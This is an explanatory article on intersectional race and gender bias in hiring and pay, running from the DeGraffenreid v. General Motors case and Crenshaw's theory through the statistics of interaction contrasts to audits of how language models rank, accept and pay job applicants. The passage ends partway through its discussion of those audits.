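# Intersectional bias in language models: how race and gender combine in hiring and pay recommendations

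## Race, gender and their combination in hiring

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write, compare or judge other text. Employers use these models to sort job applications, and job seekers use them to write résumés. Researchers who test the models for bias often take one application, change the name to suggest a different race or gender, and see whether the model's answer changes. The simplest tests compare Black names with White ones, or women's names with men's. These single-axis comparisons look at race or gender alone and average over the other. They can miss intersectional bias, which is a difference in treatment between combined groups (people who share both a race and a gender, such as Black women or Hispanic men).

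The idea of intersectional bias is older than language models. It comes from American employment law, and in large part from a lawsuit over layoffs at a car factory.

### The General Motors case

In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors (GM) and the autoworkers' union. GM's St. Louis plant laid off the most recently hired workers first, and the women argued that this rule continued the effects of past discrimination, because people could not build up seniority at a plant that would not hire them.

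The Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the facts, which were largely undisputed. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It kept women off most assembly work. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. GM then hired six Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 workers, under 2%, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 a recession led the plant to cut about a quarter of its workforce, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

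Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race and by sex. In 1976, the trial judge held that the women could sue over one or the other, "but not a combination of both". On sex, the judge reasoned that GM had hired women before the Act took effect, so the seniority system had no past exclusion of women to perpetuate, though the women GM had hired were White. On race, the judge thought the claim viable but wanted it joined to another race case pending against GM. When the judge in that case refused, the court dismissed the women's suit entirely.

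The court never reached the question of whether GM's employment of Black men defeated the race claim, though summaries of the case often say GM won on that argument. Still, the presence of Black men shows the problem with considering race and sex separately. A plant with no Black women can have a respectable number of Black employees if it hires Black men, and a respectable number of women if it hires white women.

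On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning. It upheld the dismissal of the seniority claims on a different ground. A new Supreme Court decision protected ordinary seniority systems, even those that prolonged discrimination from before the Act. The Eighth Circuit also sent part of the case back.

### Crenshaw's argument

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the 1976 ruling famous. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) argued that the court had let White women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's experience define race discrimination, so Black women were protected only where their treatment matched that of one of those groups. *Why intersectionality can't wait* (Crenshaw, 2015), written for a general audience, summarized the plaintiffs' account that the plant's jobs for Black people were men's jobs and its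 jobs for women were for Whites.

Her 1989 article also covers *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, which went wrong in nearly the opposite way. A Black woman alleged that the company passed over women and Black workers for promotion. The court would not let her represent women in general, because she had complained of discrimination against her as a Black woman. She therefore could not rely on the company's overall figures for sex or race, only on those for Black women, who were too few to support her claim. The court calculated that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought the group up to its expected share. Anyone who audits combined groups has the same problem, because each extra division of the data leaves fewer people in each cell.

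Crenshaw acknowledges that her criticisms may seem inconsistent, since she objects in one case that the court treated Black women as no different from White women, and in the other that it treated them as too different. She answers by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection. A car may hit someone standing there from any direction, or several cars may hit them at once, and it makes little sense to refuse help until somebody has identified the driver. Similarly, a Black woman may face the discrimination that White women face, the kind that Black men face, or both together. She may also face discrimination aimed at Black women in particular, which is not the sum of the other two.

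Black women can come out worst because the separate penalties for race and gender both fall on them, or because of an interaction, an extra effect that neither penalty predicts. The GM headcounts cannot separate these explanations, or show what would have happened to a given applicant had she been White, or a man. Researchers need an experiment to find out what would have happened to her.

### The correspondence experiment

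Economists struggle to measure discrimination from employment records because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. Two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. Some researchers tried to solve this by sending matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two people match in every respect, and the actors knew the purpose of the study.

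A correspondence experiment does without the actors. Researchers send employers written applications from invented people, assign the names at random, and count the replies. Because chance alone decides which résumé carries which name, any systematic difference in replies comes from the name. (Whether employers read a name as race, as class or as something else is a separate dispute.)

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They found distinctively Black and White first names in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped names that did not suggest the intended race. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two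 weaker résumés, and gave one résumé in each pair a Black name and the other a White name.

Résumés with White names received a callback, meaning an invitation to interview, 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with Black names. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

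Across all jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the racial gap looks similar for women and men. Employers called White women 49% more often than Black women, and White men 52% more often than Black men. But the researchers used women's names for both office and sales jobs and men's names almost entirely for sales, so these figures compare different mixes of work. The pattern looks less consistent in the rates they report for each type of job.

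| Résumés | White names | Black names | Gap in points | White rate ÷ Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, administrative jobs | 10.46% | 6.55% | 3.91 | 1.60 |
| Women, sales jobs | 8.37% | 6.83% | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Men, almost all sales jobs | 8.87% | 5.83% | 3.04 | 1.52 |

In sales, Black men did worst and the race gap among men was about twice the gap among women, but chance could easily have produced the difference between the two gaps. That difference is 1.5 points, and its standard error is about 2.3 points, by a rough calculation from the published rates and sample sizes. The race gap among women in sales is not distinguishable from zero. The solid result is that Black women faced a large penalty relative to White women in office jobs, but the experiment has too few men in those jobs for a comparison by gender.

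Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a far bigger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 84,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send eight applications to each job, in pairs with one Black and one White name. Half the names were women's. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. With other characteristics held constant, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, smaller than in the earlier study and measured much more precisely.

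Discrimination varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but some firms clearly preferred men and others women. The gender gap varied more across companies than the race gap, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points compared with 1.9.

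These headline results cover race and gender separately, so they leave the question about Black women open. An average gender gap of zero could mean that gender made no difference within either race, or that being a woman helped White applicants and hurt Black applicants by the same amount, or the reverse.

### Three predictions about who fares worst

Social scientists have had theories about this for decades, and the theories disagree.

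The oldest account, double jeopardy, holds that Black women carry one disadvantage for race and another for gender, and that the two add up, leaving them below both White women and Black men. (The sociologist Deborah King argued in 1988 that the disadvantages multiply instead.) The Hughes Helicopters figures that Crenshaw reports show Black women below both groups. Between 1976 and 1979, Black men held 9% to 11% of first-level supervisor posts, White women 2% to 3%, and Black women 0% to 2%. There were no Black women in the top five labor grades. These figures are shares of posts, not promotion rates, so they depend partly on how many people from each group worked there.

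The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto proposed a different account, the subordinate male target hypothesis, which holds that racial discrimination falls hardest on minority men because men in the dominant group see them as rivals. If so, the race gap should be wider among men than among women. The sales callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan lean toward this pattern, subject to the doubts already noted. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, go further and describe Black men as often the most disadvantaged group in employment. That claim is too broad for the callback evidence here, in which Black men rank lowest in one kind of job and their rank in the other can't be determined.

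Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach proposed the theory of intersectional invisibility in 2008. If people picture a man when they think of a Black person, and a White person when they think of a woman, they overlook Black women, who fit neither stereotype. The GM cushion room is a fair example, because the plant had work it considered suitable for women but no Black women doing it. However, Black women may also escape the hostility that goes with the stereotype of a Black man. The theory is therefore hard to refute with callback rates alone, since it can explain either a smaller or a larger penalty for Black women.

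Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Double jeopardy concerns a group's final position, while the subordinate male target hypothesis concerns the size of the race gap among men and among women, so both can be right about the same workforce. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' series on the median weekly earnings of full-time workers, Black women have long earned less than Black men, who earn less than White women, and Hispanic women earn the least. Double jeopardy predicts this order. But the gap between men and women has typically been narrower among Black workers than among White workers, so the race gap is wider among men, as the subordinate male target hypothesis predicts. Asian women earn more than White women, which fits none of the three theories well. The series does not adjust for occupation or education, so it shows what people earn but gives little evidence of how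 any one employer treated them.

### Where language models enter hiring

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. Different tools write job descriptions, search for candidates, extract information from résumés and match it to vacancies, assess personality, or analyze video interviews. Not all of them use language models, and a single job application may pass through components from several vendors. They point out that a tool that reads résumés can be unbiased by itself and still contribute to a biased result when an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cutoff.

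To rank applicants, the software turns the job description and each résumé into a long list of numbers that represents its content, measures how close each résumé is to the job description, and passes the closest ones to a recruiter. Wilson and Caliskan simulated this kind of screening. An employer can also show a model one application at a time and ask for a score or a yes or no. A model that rates applications this way can approve everyone, whereas in a ranking one candidate can move up only if another moves down.

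The same general-purpose models can also summarize an application for a manager or propose a starting salary. Applicants use them to write résumés and cover letters, and can ask them what pay to request. A model could therefore lower a Black woman's salary both through the figure it suggests to the employer and through the figure it suggests to her.

Researchers have adapted the correspondence experiment to language models with little change. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) follow the design of Kline and colleagues but send the applications to models instead of employers. They prepare each profile in four versions, for a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man, changing only the name. An employer would notice the same résumé under four names, but a model that receives each version in a separate conversation cannot compare them. Researchers can also repeat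 the test across thousands of job postings, which largely removes the shortage of data that defeated Moore's case. Each result still holds only for the model and instructions used.

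## How separate averages hide gaps between combined groups

A researcher who sends a model four versions of one application gets back four numbers, one for each combination of race and gender. The researcher averages those numbers in pairs to report a race gap and a gender gap, but very different sets of four numbers can produce the same averages. The table gives three invented examples, each with the same number of applicants in all four groups.

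| Invented example | White men | White women | Black or Hispanic men | Black or Hispanic women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling: callbacks, Black and White | 30% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Adding: salary offers, Hispanic and White | $100,000 | $98,000 | $97,000 | $95,000 |
| Scale: callbacks, Black and White | 10% | 8% | 5% | 4% |

### Effects that cancel

In the cancelling example, men, women, White applicants and Black applicants all average 35%, so someone who audited this employer by race and then by gender would find no gap. Yet White women hear back 10 percentage points more often than White men, and Black women 10 points less often than Black men. The lowest rate among the four combined groups is three quarters of the highest, which would fail the four-fifths rule that American regulators use as a rough screen for discrimination, even though the ratios for race alone and gender alone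 are both 1.

A main effect is the average difference that one attribute makes across both values of the other. The interaction contrast is the gender gap within one race minus the gender gap within the other. In these formulas each group's name stands for its callback rate or average salary:

- Main effect of gender = ½ × [(White women − White men) + (Black women − Black men)]
- Main effect of race = ½ × [(Black men − White men) + (Black women − White women)]
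- Interaction contrast = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

The gender gap is +10 points among White applicants and −10 among Black applicants, so the main effect of gender is zero and the interaction contrast is −20. Subtracting the race gap among men from the race gap among women gives the same −20. The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) call this quantity the standard interaction contrast in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*. Epidemiologists often study whether two exposures together do more harm than the sum of each alone.

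The contrast is also the gap between a group's actual result and the result predicted by adding the separate race and gender differences. White men get 30%, and White women and Black men each get 10 points more, so the prediction for Black women is 50%. They get 30%, and the 20-point shortfall is the interaction. Some researchers start from the overall average instead. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of language models using fictional Indian people, defines the interaction that way, and its formula would give −5 points here. Two papers can therefore report interactions of different sizes from identical results.

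Exact cancellation is an extreme case. A penalty on only one combined group will lower both single-attribute averages by a smaller amount, and will seem to affect people it doesn't. In a 1999 experiment by Kevin Schulman and colleagues, doctors watched actors playing heart patients and decided whom to refer for a cardiac test. They referred about 91% of White men, White women and Black men, but only 79% of Black women. The average referral rate was 85% for women and 85% for Black patients, which looks like a penalty on all women and all Black people. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health*, a review of statistical methods, cites the experiment as a case where the effects of race and gender do not simply add together.

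Pooling can shrink a gap in real data too. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025), which tests models that predict a number instead of a yes or no, reports a case where racial unfairness was larger among men and among women, measured separately, than among everyone together.

### Effects that add

In the salary example, women average $96,500 and men $98,500, a gap of about 2%. Hispanic applicants average $96,000 and White applicants $99,000, a gap of about 3%. But Hispanic women get $5,000, or 5%, less than White men. The interaction contrast is zero despite this gap, because the gender gap is $2,000 within each ethnic group.

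Whether that $5,000 contains an interaction matters mostly for the remedy. Without an interaction, an employer could close the whole gap by removing the gender penalty and the ethnic penalty separately. That would do nothing in the cancelling example, where neither attribute carries a penalty on average. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, call the salary pattern "multiple discrimination" and reserve "intersectional discrimination" for an interaction without main effects. They point out that a victim of multiple discrimination can bring a separate complaint about each attribute. Both patterns are intersectional disparities if the term covers any difference between combined groups.

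Audits of language models often use a looser test, and report intersectional bias whenever a combined group does worse than either attribute alone would suggest. The salary example meets this test because 5% is more than either 2% or 3%. But a group can meet it without any interaction, as Rahul and colleagues illustrate with a model that rates people on two scales. Compared with a Hindu man, the model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects only add, a Muslim woman differs from the Hindu man by 3 points on one scale and 4 on the other, which by Pythagoras's theorem puts her 5 points away, farther than either attribute alone would. The test can also miss a real interaction when the two attributes have opposite effects that nearly cancel, because the combined group can stay close to the reference even after the interaction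 has moved it.

### Differences and ratios

Whether the third example shows an interaction depends on how one compares the rates. White women hear back 80% as often as White men, and Black women 80% as often as Black men. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale, which compares ratios. The gender gap is 2 points among White applicants and 1 point among Black applicants, so the contrast is +1 and there is an interaction on the additive scale, which compares differences.

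Both calculations are correct. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain that if two factors both affect an outcome and don't interact on one of these scales, they must interact on the other. So saying only that race and gender "interact" conveys little more than that both matter. The interaction can even be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In the lung cancer data they use, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.5% for people exposed to both. The last figure is 3 percentage points more than addition predicts but only 78% of what multiplication predicts.

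VanderWeele and Knol think researchers should always check the additive scale because it shows how many people are affected. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Similarly, closing the gender gap in the third example would bring 20 more callbacks per 1,000 White women and 10 more per 1,000 Black women.

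That reasoning works less well for discrimination. The gender gap among Black applicants is small in percentage points partly because Black men get so few callbacks, and a rate close to zero can't fall much further. Ratios handle this better, but they depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Rejection rates in the example are 90%, 92%, 95% and 96%. Women's rejection rate is 2.2% higher than men's among White applicants and 1.1% higher among Black applicants, so counting rejections produces an interaction on the ratio scale as well. Switching from acceptances to rejections changes only the sign of the additive contrast. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses a third scale, based on odds. Its results are nearly the same as those from callback ratios when callbacks are rare, but can differ a lot when a model accepts most applicants.

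VanderWeele and Knol suggest reporting both differences and ratios, which seems right for hiring too. For salaries, the choice between them usually matters less. In the second example, multiplying the two penalties gives a predicted salary of $95,060 for Hispanic women, only $60 more than adding them.

### Being worst off is different from having an interaction

*Intersectional equity in health care*, a Swedish study of how gender and education affect the use of health services, separates these two things with a method it credits to Jackson. The method takes the gap between the doubly disadvantaged group and the most privileged one, then subtracts the gap for each attribute alone. The remainder is the interaction contrast. The table applies the method to the three invented examples, with White men as the reference group.

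| Invented example | Black or Hispanic women − White men | White women − White men | Black or Hispanic men − White men | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | 0 points | +10 | +10 | −20 |
| Adding | −$5,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,000 | $0 |
| Scale | −6 points | −2 | −5 | +1 |

Hispanic women are worst off in the salary example, which has no interaction. Black women are worst off in the scale example, even though the interaction leaves them 1 point better off than addition predicts. In the cancelling example, the interaction is very large, but Black women tie with White men, so an auditor who compared only those two groups would see no gap.

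An interaction can also change which group ranks last, and it may have put Black men last in the sales jobs that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied.

In tests of face recognition systems, Black women had the highest error rates, and an interaction between race and gender made those rates higher than the two separate effects would predict. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, cites Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates were at most 0.3% for White men, between 1.7% and 7.1% for White women, between 0.7% and 12% for Black men, and between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women. Even the highest rates for White women and Black men add up to only 19.1%, which is less than the lowest rate for Black women.

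### Unequal groups

Real applicant pools seldom contain equal numbers of each group. Suppose the callback rates are the same as in the cancelling example, but the 1,000 applicants are 450 White men, 450 White women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women. Women now average 39% and men 31%. The employer can truthfully say that women's callback rate is 8 points higher than men's, even though Black women's rate is 10 points lower than Black men's. White women make up 90% of the women, so the women's average mostly reflects their rate.

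Differences in the mix of men and women can also create a race gap in the averages when an employer ignores race. For example, an employer might call back 40% of men and 30% of women, regardless of race. If 60% of the White applicants are men but only 40% of the Black applicants are, the callback rate is 36% for White applicants and 34% for Black applicants. This 2-point gap arises because the employer calls back women less often and women make up a larger share of the Black applicants. Correspondence experiments can avoid both problems because the researcher decides how many applications each group sends, whereas the mix in hiring records depends on who applied.

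### Fairness gerrymandering

Computer scientists have also studied the cancelling pattern. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier, a program that sorts cases into yes and no, that accepts every Black man and White woman but rejects every Black woman and White man. If the four groups are the same size, the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it satisfies statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, for race and for gender separately. Kearns and colleagues use the term fairness gerrymandering when a rule looks fair on each attribute but badly fails the same test on their combinations. The name comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

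Gaps between combined groups can arise without anyone intending them. If a developer adjusts a model until its average results are equal for men and women, and then for Black and White people, neither adjustment directly limits how differently the model treats Black women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often met the fairness standard for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between combined groups.

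Kearns and colleagues propose to apply the fairness test to every group that one can define from the protected attributes. They do not demand fairness for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. For each group, their statistical parity version requires that

(group's share of the population) × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ,

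where γ (gamma) is a small number that the auditor chooses. With γ set at 0.01, Black women in the cancelling example score 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the employer fails. But in the pool of 1,000, where Black women are 5% of applicants, they score only 0.0025. Their treatment is the same as before, and they no longer count as evidence of unfairness.

The test includes a group's size because estimates for small groups are unreliable. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that this lowers the standard for the people a fairness test should protect. With γ at 0.01, the test gives essentially no protection to any group below 1% of the population. Including size also gives auditors a reason to avoid collecting data on small groups. If a model is accurate for 85% of people overall and 15% of a small group, the score is 0.007 when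 the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%. Gathering more data on the group turns a pass into a fail, even though the model has not changed. This is a serious defect in a test of hiring, where the groups in question are often the smallest.

Dropping the size factor brings back the shortage of data, because every yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes make 1,024 groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a plausible European audit that covers six attributes, including nationality, ethnicity and gender but not age.

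Checking so many groups is also hard for a computer. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning. If a classifier treats some group differently, knowing who belongs to that group helps to predict its decisions. So the auditor has to find a description of people, using only protected attributes, that predicts the decisions somewhat better than guessing. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can always do this in a reasonable time, even for groups as simple as "Black and female and over 40". In practice, ordinary statistical methods often succeed, and Kearns and colleagues used them on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. An audit of two genders and four races has only eight combined groups, so the auditor can check each one.

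These tests measure disparity but do not identify interactions. Kanubala and Valera generated artificial loan decisions with known biases and used them to test several measures of intersectional fairness, including the one from Kearns and colleagues. The measures were more sensitive to penalties that add up than to pure interactions. This is a weakness for detecting interactions, but not for finding out who is worst off.

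### The objection that intersectionality is not a statistic

Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rahul and colleagues read this as a prediction about the interaction contrast, though they call that reading a working definition rather than the theory's own.

Many scholars of intersectionality think this reading misses the point. Kong argues that the theory is about how racism and sexism work together as systems of power, whereas equal rates across subgroups deal only with people's attributes. A developer might fix the errors in face recognition by adding photographs of Black women. Kong wants to know why the collections had so few to begin with, and looks at who gathers the images and whom technology companies hire. Kong also argues that anyone who relies on subgroups must either keep splitting them forever or stop at an arbitrary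 point and risk gerrymandering among the groups left out.

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to fairness measures for subgroups and said little about social context or power. In *Health Inequalities, Intersectionality, and Justice*, Blacksher (2026) similarly criticizes health research, where studies may record a person's race and gender but not the racism and sexism around them.

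The critics do not want researchers to stop measuring. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright, and Blacksher credits the joint study of race and gender with finding inequalities that would otherwise stay hidden. Other scholars defend the statistics more directly. Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, argue that some typical claims in the literature are causal claims that researchers can test. Block, Golder and Golder (2023), in *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, argue against the common view and say that statistical models of interaction can evaluate the theory. They count 15 ways that two attributes with two values each could combine to affect an outcome, so researchers must specify which one the theory predicts.

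A zero contrast does not refute Crenshaw. *Understanding unequal ageing* treats intersectionality as a framework for understanding power and difference, and says that the large health gaps between combined groups seem to come mostly from additive effects.

A measured gap is good evidence about outcomes. If a model offers Hispanic women $5,000 less, they are $5,000 worse off whatever the reason. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) say their tests of six models capture only a narrower, observable part of Crenshaw's concept.

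The objection does identify something that experiments with names leave out, because they give all four applicants the same work history. A test at General Motors that gave every worker the same seniority and changed only the names would have shown nothing wrong with laying off the newest workers first.

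## Experiments in which a model picks among candidates

In a forced choice, a model must pick one of several candidates, so even a slight preference among equally qualified people can decide who gets the job. Three studies from 2024 made models choose in order to compare groups defined by both race and gender, though in one of them the model chose whether to accept or reject a single applicant. All three studies tested models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

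### Which women gained

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3, to choose the best candidate for a job from a list of first names, without résumés. They told each model that it was a hiring manager and that the candidates had similar education and experience, and asked it to reply with only the chosen name. The researchers took first names from American voter and mortgage records, kept those whose bearers had at least an 80% chance of belonging to one racial group, and drew 40 for each combination of gender and race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). They tested these 320 names in 40 occupations.

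In one version, each list had eight names, one from each combined group, in shuffled order. The researchers ran 400 lists per occupation, so a model with no preference would pick each group about 50 times. Both models picked some groups more often than others in all 40 occupations. The table shows the number of occupations in which each group was picked most often.

| Group chosen most often | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
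|---|---|---|
| White women | 28 | 26 |
| White men | 10 | 5 |
| Black women | 0 | 1 |
| Black men | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic women | 0 | 1 |
| Hispanic men | 0 | 2 |
| Asian women | 0 | 1 |
| Asian men | 1 | 2 |

Nghiem and colleagues also looked at gender alone, in the 30 occupations they could match to US labor statistics. GPT-3.5 picked women's names more than half the time in 23 of the 30, and Llama 3 in 22. Women are the majority of workers in only 15 of them, so the models weren't simply reflecting the makeup of the workforce. Both models appeared to favor women when race was ignored, but Black, Hispanic and Asian women together came first in none of the 40 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in three for Llama 3.

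The two results are compatible. If a model picks the White woman 100 times out of 400 and each of the other seven candidates about 43 times, women get 57% of the jobs. That advantage comes entirely from White women, because Black, Hispanic and Asian women are picked no more often than men of their own race.

Counts of first places can't prove that this is exactly what happened, because they don't show who came second. Asian women, for example, could have finished just behind White women everywhere. But another version of the experiment supports the same interpretation. When each list had four women, one of each race, White women came first in 35 of 40 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 29 of the 39 where the split was clearly uneven for Llama 3. Black and Hispanic women together led in one occupation for GPT-3.5 and four for Llama 3. The advantage for women in these models seems to have been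 mostly an advantage for White women.

White men had a smaller lead in the lists of men, especially with Llama 3, where they came first in 18 of 36 occupations and Asian men in 10. Some of the occupations for which the models favored Black names matched stereotypes. GPT-3.5 favored them for rapper, and Llama 3 favored them for rapper, singer and social worker.

Even the preference for women depended on the task. When Nghiem and colleagues asked the same models to recommend salaries, the models tended to give the highest figures to White men rather than White women. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.9 percentage points when Gao and colleagues sent it one application at a time.

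### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied candidates who compete without the model ever naming a winner. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. They ranked the résumés with three embedding models, which turn text into numbers instead of writing a reply. All three models derive from the same one, Mistral-7B. The procedure went as follows:

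1. The researchers put a name at the top of a résumé. The first name suggested a Black or White man or woman. The last name was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.
2. The model turned the résumé into a list of numbers. It did the same for the job description, together with an instruction to find matching résumés.
3. The researchers measured how close the two lists were, using cosine similarity. This treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them, so two arrows that point the same way score 1. They averaged the score over ten wordings of the instruction.
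4. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest scores.
5. They used a chi-square test, which compares the number selected from each group with an even split, to see whether chance could explain the difference. Every group had entered the same number of résumés.

Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for each comparison. Résumés from the right occupation scored higher than résumés from other occupations, so the ranking did some useful screening. The table shows how often each side won by more than chance would explain.

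| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's names and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |

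Black men did worst, losing to White men in every test and to Black women in two thirds of tests. Black women lost to White women in only about half. The subordinate male target hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which the race gap is more consistent among men than among women. Wilson and Caliskan compared only pairs that shared a race or a gender, so they never tested Black women directly against White men.

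Men's names won the overall gender comparison far more often than women's, but within each race women's names won more often. This may be partly because each comparison had its own pool of résumés and its own top 10%, and partly because the table counts every win equally, whatever its size. An auditor who had only the overall result would have thought that a woman's name was a disadvantage, even though it usually helped Black candidates.

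Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the combined bias by race and gender is not the sum of the separate biases. That is plausible, but a count of significant tests is poor evidence for it. Calculating the interaction contrast requires the selection rates, because gaps of one point and 20 points can each count as one significant result.

The ranking may also be unstable. The White names in the main experiment were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black names, to reflect the population. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names won 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a later study of hiring models, found that embedding models could be as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender. General instability is unlikely to explain why Black men lost in 27 out of 27 tests. But those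 tests reused the same names in three closely related models, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 independent tests would be.

Results also vary by job. Wilson and Caliskan describe a 2024 test in which Bloomberg reporters had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank candidates. Black women ranked first for software engineering jobs in 11% of tests, slightly below the 12.5% expected from an even split among eight groups. Hispanic women were twice as likely as men to rank first for human resources jobs. Retail was the only job in which no group was at a disadvantage.

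### Accepting or rejecting one applicant

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked models to write an email telling a single applicant the result of a job application. The prompt didn't give the result, so the model had to choose whether to accept or reject the person, even with no rival candidates.

An and colleagues built 820 prompt templates by combining 41 job settings (40 occupations and one with no job named), four descriptions of the applicant's qualifications and five phrasings. They inserted 300 first names into these templates, 50 for each combination of gender and race or ethnicity (White, Black or Hispanic). Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 wrote more than two million emails in total. A separate classifier, which was not given the names, sorted the emails into acceptances and rejections. The table gives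 acceptance rates for the three models that were run on all 41 job settings, with a simple average.

| Applicants | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 54.88% | 49.65% | 34.02% | 46.18% |
| White men | 57.16% | 49.51% | 33.14% | 46.60% |
| Black women | 57.16% | 50.70% | 33.05% | 46.97% |
| Black men | 55.90% | 49.45% | 32.46% | 45.94% |
| Hispanic women | 56.99% | 49.02% | 32.26% | 46.09% |
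| Hispanic men | 54.90% | 47.36% | 30.38% | 44.21% |

An and colleagues report that Hispanic men were the least accepted group overall and White men the most accepted. The first claim is well supported, since Hispanic men came last with both Llama 2 models tested and almost tied for last with Mistral. The second is doubtful because Black women have a slightly higher average than White men in these figures. With each of the five models, the best and worst groups differed by only 1.6 to 3.8 points.

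The penalty for Hispanic names fell almost entirely on men. On average, the models accepted Hispanic women about as often as White women, but accepted Hispanic men 2.4 points less often than White men. In Nghiem and colleagues' lists, by contrast, an advantage for women went mostly to one race.

Mistral also showed gender gaps in opposite directions that nearly cancelled out. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 42.9% of White women and 52.8% of White men. Among Black applicants it accepted 51.2% of women and 48.6% of men, and among Hispanic applicants 51.1% of women and 45.1% of men. Averaged over the three groups, the rates are 48.4% for women and 48.8% for men, so a test of gender alone would have found almost no gap, despite the 10-point penalty for White women. The gender gap differs by 12.6 points between Black and White applicants (the interaction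 contrast).

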